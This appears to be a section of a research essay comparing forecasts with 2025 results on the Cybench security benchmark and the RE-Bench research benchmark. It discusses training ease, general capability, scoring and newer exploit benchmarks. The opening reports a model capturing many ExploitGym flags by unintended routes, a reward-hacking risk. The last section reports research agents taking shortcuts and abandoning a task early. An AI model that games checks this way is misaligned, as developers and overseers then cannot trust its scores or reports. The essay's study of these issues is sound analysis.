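Security checks have flaws too. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 through the intended vulnerability and 69 by other routes. A company that trained a model on these flags would reward successful hacking, but not always the skill it meant to train.

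### Why easy checking is not enough

RE-Bench also scores its tasks automatically. Respondents who forecast 1.2 or more cited its fast feedback as one reason, and Epoch AI agrees that the tasks are unusually "clean", with good feedback and little work to do in parallel.

During an attempt, RE-Bench may give an agent better feedback than Cybench, where the agent often gets no confirmation until it finds the flag. Security tasks are better suited to training, where a company needs thousands of quick attempts with reliable results. This advantage is smaller over some research tasks, because a GPU kernel takes far less time to test than a newly trained language model.

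This explanation fits software tasks less well. They come with tests that a program can run, and companies train models on them heavily. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that agentic and competitive coding made up 68% of the model's reinforcement-learning tasks and security made up 4%. The rest were tool use, design and following long contexts, with no separate category for machine-learning research. Yet the score on SWE-bench Verified was 7.1 points below the median forecast. It should have been far above the forecast if ease of training alone made scores beat forecasts.

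Some forecasters had allowed for heavy training on SWE-bench Verified. Ease of training can explain the forecasting error on Cybench only if respondents overlooked it there, and the few dozen written reasons do not show whether they did. Xiaomi's training mix is from 2026, and other companies may have trained more on security in 2025.

### OpenAI's internal security scores

Scores on OpenAI's own professional capture-the-flag tasks were an early sign of fast progress. Binksmith and colleagues cite 23% for o1, 58% for o3 and 70% for deep research. These figures appear to come from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, five weeks after the survey closed.

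A forecaster could have used them that March. The log-odds rose by 1.53 from o1 to o3 and by 2.06 from o1 to deep research. The table adds those gains to the Cybench baseline that respondents saw and to o1's higher score of 45%.

| Cybench baseline | With the gain from o1 to o3 | With the gain from o1 to deep research |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 71% | 81% |
| 45% | 79% | 86% |

All four forecasts are closer to the actual result of 82% than the survey's median of 62% was. The method assumes that scores on the two sets of tasks rise at the same rate, which nobody had shown. It also leaves out any progress in the remaining ten months of 2025, and including some would have pushed most of the four forecasts above 82%.

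However, anyone extending the trend in the results available while the survey was open would have expected little progress. OpenAI's system card for o1 reported that the model solved 13% of the professional tasks with 12 attempts at each, compared with 16% for the earlier o1-preview. OpenAI later gave a figure of 23% for o1, so the test or the way OpenAI ran it probably changed.

OpenAI's risk ratings also gave no sign of a coming surge in security skills. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini "low" for cybersecurity but "medium" for model autonomy, partly because it had become better at research engineering. A year later, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as "high" in cybersecurity for the first time but judged that it did not reach "high" in AI self-improvement. This reversal is only weak evidence that security skills had grown faster, because the two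 ratings have different thresholds and OpenAI revised its framework between the two assessments.

OpenAI's later scores aren't comparable with its earlier ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports a rise from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The older o3 had scored 58%, so OpenAI must have changed the tasks or the scoring before testing GPT-5. In the new series, the log-odds rose by 2.15 in three months, as much as the log-odds of the best Cybench score rose in all of 2025.

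### One general capability

A rival explanation is that most benchmarks measure much the same thing. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, like the scale that Ho and colleagues built. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark with a steep S-shaped curve is likely to reach its maximum quickly, because a small gain in general capability raises the score a lot.

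Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was only somewhat higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68). Squaring these correlations shows that one ranking accounts for about 62% of the variation in another within a category, and about 46% between categories.

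Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches a similar figure with a different method. A single weighted sum of the scores, with a positive weight for every benchmark, explains about half of the variation in the data behind the index. Subject matter could explain at most the other half, which also contains noise and differences in testing. The shared half may be somewhat inflated. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher among benchmarks covering many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

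General capability can explain the contrast between Cybench and RE-Bench if Cybench has the steeper curve. From Claude 3 Sonnet to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the index rose by 14.5 points. Over the same interval, the log-odds rose by 2.28 on Cybench (0.16 per index point) and by 1.47 on RE-Bench (0.10 per index point).

Epoch AI reports that the best index score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6 points a year. Multiplying each rate by each of the two slopes gives forecasts for the end of 2025. The forecasts in the table start from the baselines that respondents saw and use a ceiling of 1.67 for RE-Bench.

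| Benchmark | At 6 index points a year | At 14 index points a year | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 58% | 83% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasts based on the faster pace come within one point of the Cybench result and within 0.05 of the RE-Bench result, without assuming any special progress in security. The survey's median forecasts fit no single pace, since the Cybench median is close to what the slower pace implies and the RE-Bench median is close to what the faster one implies. On this reading, respondents expected about the right amount of general progress but underestimated how much it would raise Cybench scores.

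The close match is partly luck. Both slopes come from two models, and the older one solved only one Cybench task. If it had solved two, the forecast would fall from 83% to 71%. The calculation also ignores which models set the results. Using the index values of Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.1), instead of assuming a steady gain of 14 points, gives forecasts of 86% on Cybench and 1.33 on RE-Bench. The actual Cybench score is slightly below that forecast, and the actual RE-Bench score is far below it. Neither version suggests that cybersecurity performance improved faster than general capability in 2025. Nobody could have known the 14-point pace in January 2025, when only a few reasoning models existed.

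OpenAI's internal scores are harder to explain by a single general capability. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have almost the same index value (150.0 and 149.6), yet the company's security score nearly tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Codex model is a specialised version that may be more capable than plain GPT-5.1, and OpenAI may have given it better tools or a larger budget. Even so, such a large jump suggests that a company can raise security scores without raising everything else as much.

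AI performance also varies across security tasks. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that leading models scored about 70% on questions about security knowledge, but 20% to 40% in contests where an agent must attack other systems while defending its own, and 22% on tasks involving robots. A good match between model and scaffold improved results in the attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6. Fast progress on Cybench therefore need not mean equally fast progress in the rest of security.

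### Pass-or-fail tasks and open-ended scores

A correct flag gets full credit on a Cybench task, and a better exploit doesn't raise the score. RE-Bench scores keep rising as solutions improve, but each further improvement can add less. In a made-up problem scored on running time, the starting code might take 100 seconds and the reference solution 50. Cutting the time from 50 to 25 seconds would raise the normalized score from 1 to 1.5. Halving it again would add only 0.25, and even a program that finished instantly would score 2. Scoring the logarithm of the running time would weaken this effect.

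Improvements also tend to become harder to find. In the run by Srikanth and colleagues, the first two successful rewrites took six attempts. The next five took 79, or about 16 each, and the last 14 attempts produced none. The exact pace is unreliable because this was one run on a different set of tasks, and two repeat runs produced only two and four successful rewrites.

The room for improvement beyond the reference solution also varies by problem. Epoch AI estimates that two of the seven RE-Bench problems have maximum scores of about 2.5 and together account for 53% of all the points available above the reference score of 1. A system could beat the reference solution on most problems and still have a modest average if it did poorly on these two.

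This may be why forecasts of 1.2 or more were too high, but it is less convincing as the main reason that RE-Bench scores rose more slowly than Cybench scores. The best RE-Bench score went from 0.61 to 1.13, so three-quarters of the gain was below 1, where the reference solution proves that improvement is possible. These scores are averages, though, and a system can be above 1 on one problem and far below it on another.

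Scoring affects how close a benchmark seems to saturation. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 97% of the time on the pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench, which makes the research tasks look about as close to saturation as Cybench.

None of this explains why the Cybench forecast was too low. The difference in scoring could have made progress slower on RE-Bench than on Cybench, but respondents forecast RE-Bench accurately. For scoring to explain the low Cybench forecast, they would have had to allow for diminishing returns on RE-Bench without seeing that Cybench lacked them, and their written reasons show little sign of that.

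### Newer benchmarks

Security scores continued to rise in 2026. On CyberGym, where agents reproduce vulnerabilities in open-source software, GPT-5.5 Cyber reached 85.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to developers' figures in *Feyospace-v1* (2026). CyberGym has many more tasks than Cybench's 40, but it can mark answers incorrectly, as *MiMo-V2.6* explains. An input passes only if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one, so a correct answer fails if the repair was incomplete. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result.

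Turning a vulnerability into a working attack is harder, and models differ more at it. The table shows each model's successes on *ExploitGym* and its value on Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Successes | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 158.7 |

GPT-5.5 had eight times as many successes as Opus 4.6, so its odds of success were at least eight times as high, a difference of at least 2.08 in log-odds. The two models are less than four points apart on the index, which would produce a difference of only about 0.6 at the Cybench slope of 0.16 per point. Either scores on this benchmark rise far more steeply with general capability than Cybench scores do, or GPT-5.5 is especially good at writing exploits.

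Refusals could be a third reason, because a model that declines to attack a system will score poorly even if it has the skill. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 and slightly higher on the index, but it had fewer than half as many successes.

Targeted training can also improve specific security skills. *Feyospace-v1* trained an open model on examples of exploit development and tested it on ExploitBench, which divides an attack into five stages. Before training, the model got no further than reproducing a vulnerability. Afterwards, it began to build the components of an attack on a specific target but still could not take full control.

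There is no matching comparison for research benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning contests. The improved agents beat the original, although one from the middle of the run did better than the final one. These results compare different agent designs within one study, so they don't measure how fast the best AI systems improved from year to year. The 2026 security scores show that rapid progress continued beyond Cybench, but they can't be used to tell whether research skills grew more slowly.

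### What RE-Bench leaves out

RE-Bench gives an agent a problem, working code and a score to improve. A researcher also has to choose the hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it and recognise when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this wider set of skills, using the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credit for computing to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

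The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and prepared complete manuscripts, with only occasional human help on logistics. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

Poor judgement caused more trouble than a lack of time or money. One agent discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the method it had been asked to design could not exist. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold had similar problems, though that model spent its whole budget in just over two days.

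Before the experiments, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted what would happen. Not everyone answered every question.

| Outcome | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A paper worth at least a "weak accept" | Median chance of 30% | Neither paper |
| Findings of interest to the original authors | Median chance of 60% | A few minor ones |
| Shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
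| A loop of errors the agent could not fix | 9 of 11 expected one | No |

Their clearest mistake was underestimating how well AI would do the engineering, the part of research closest to what RE-Bench measures. They predicted its failures of judgement more accurately. The evidence comes from a small group and only two papers, but it suggests that forecasts about "AI research" can be too low for one part of the work and about right for another.

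The study has other limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research.

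Judging research may be easier to automate than doing it. The agents' own reviewing step never accepted a draft, and its reviews included many of the objections that human reviewers later made. But there were only two papers, both bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, companies could use its verdicts as a reward to train models on open-ended projects, as they now do with security tasks.
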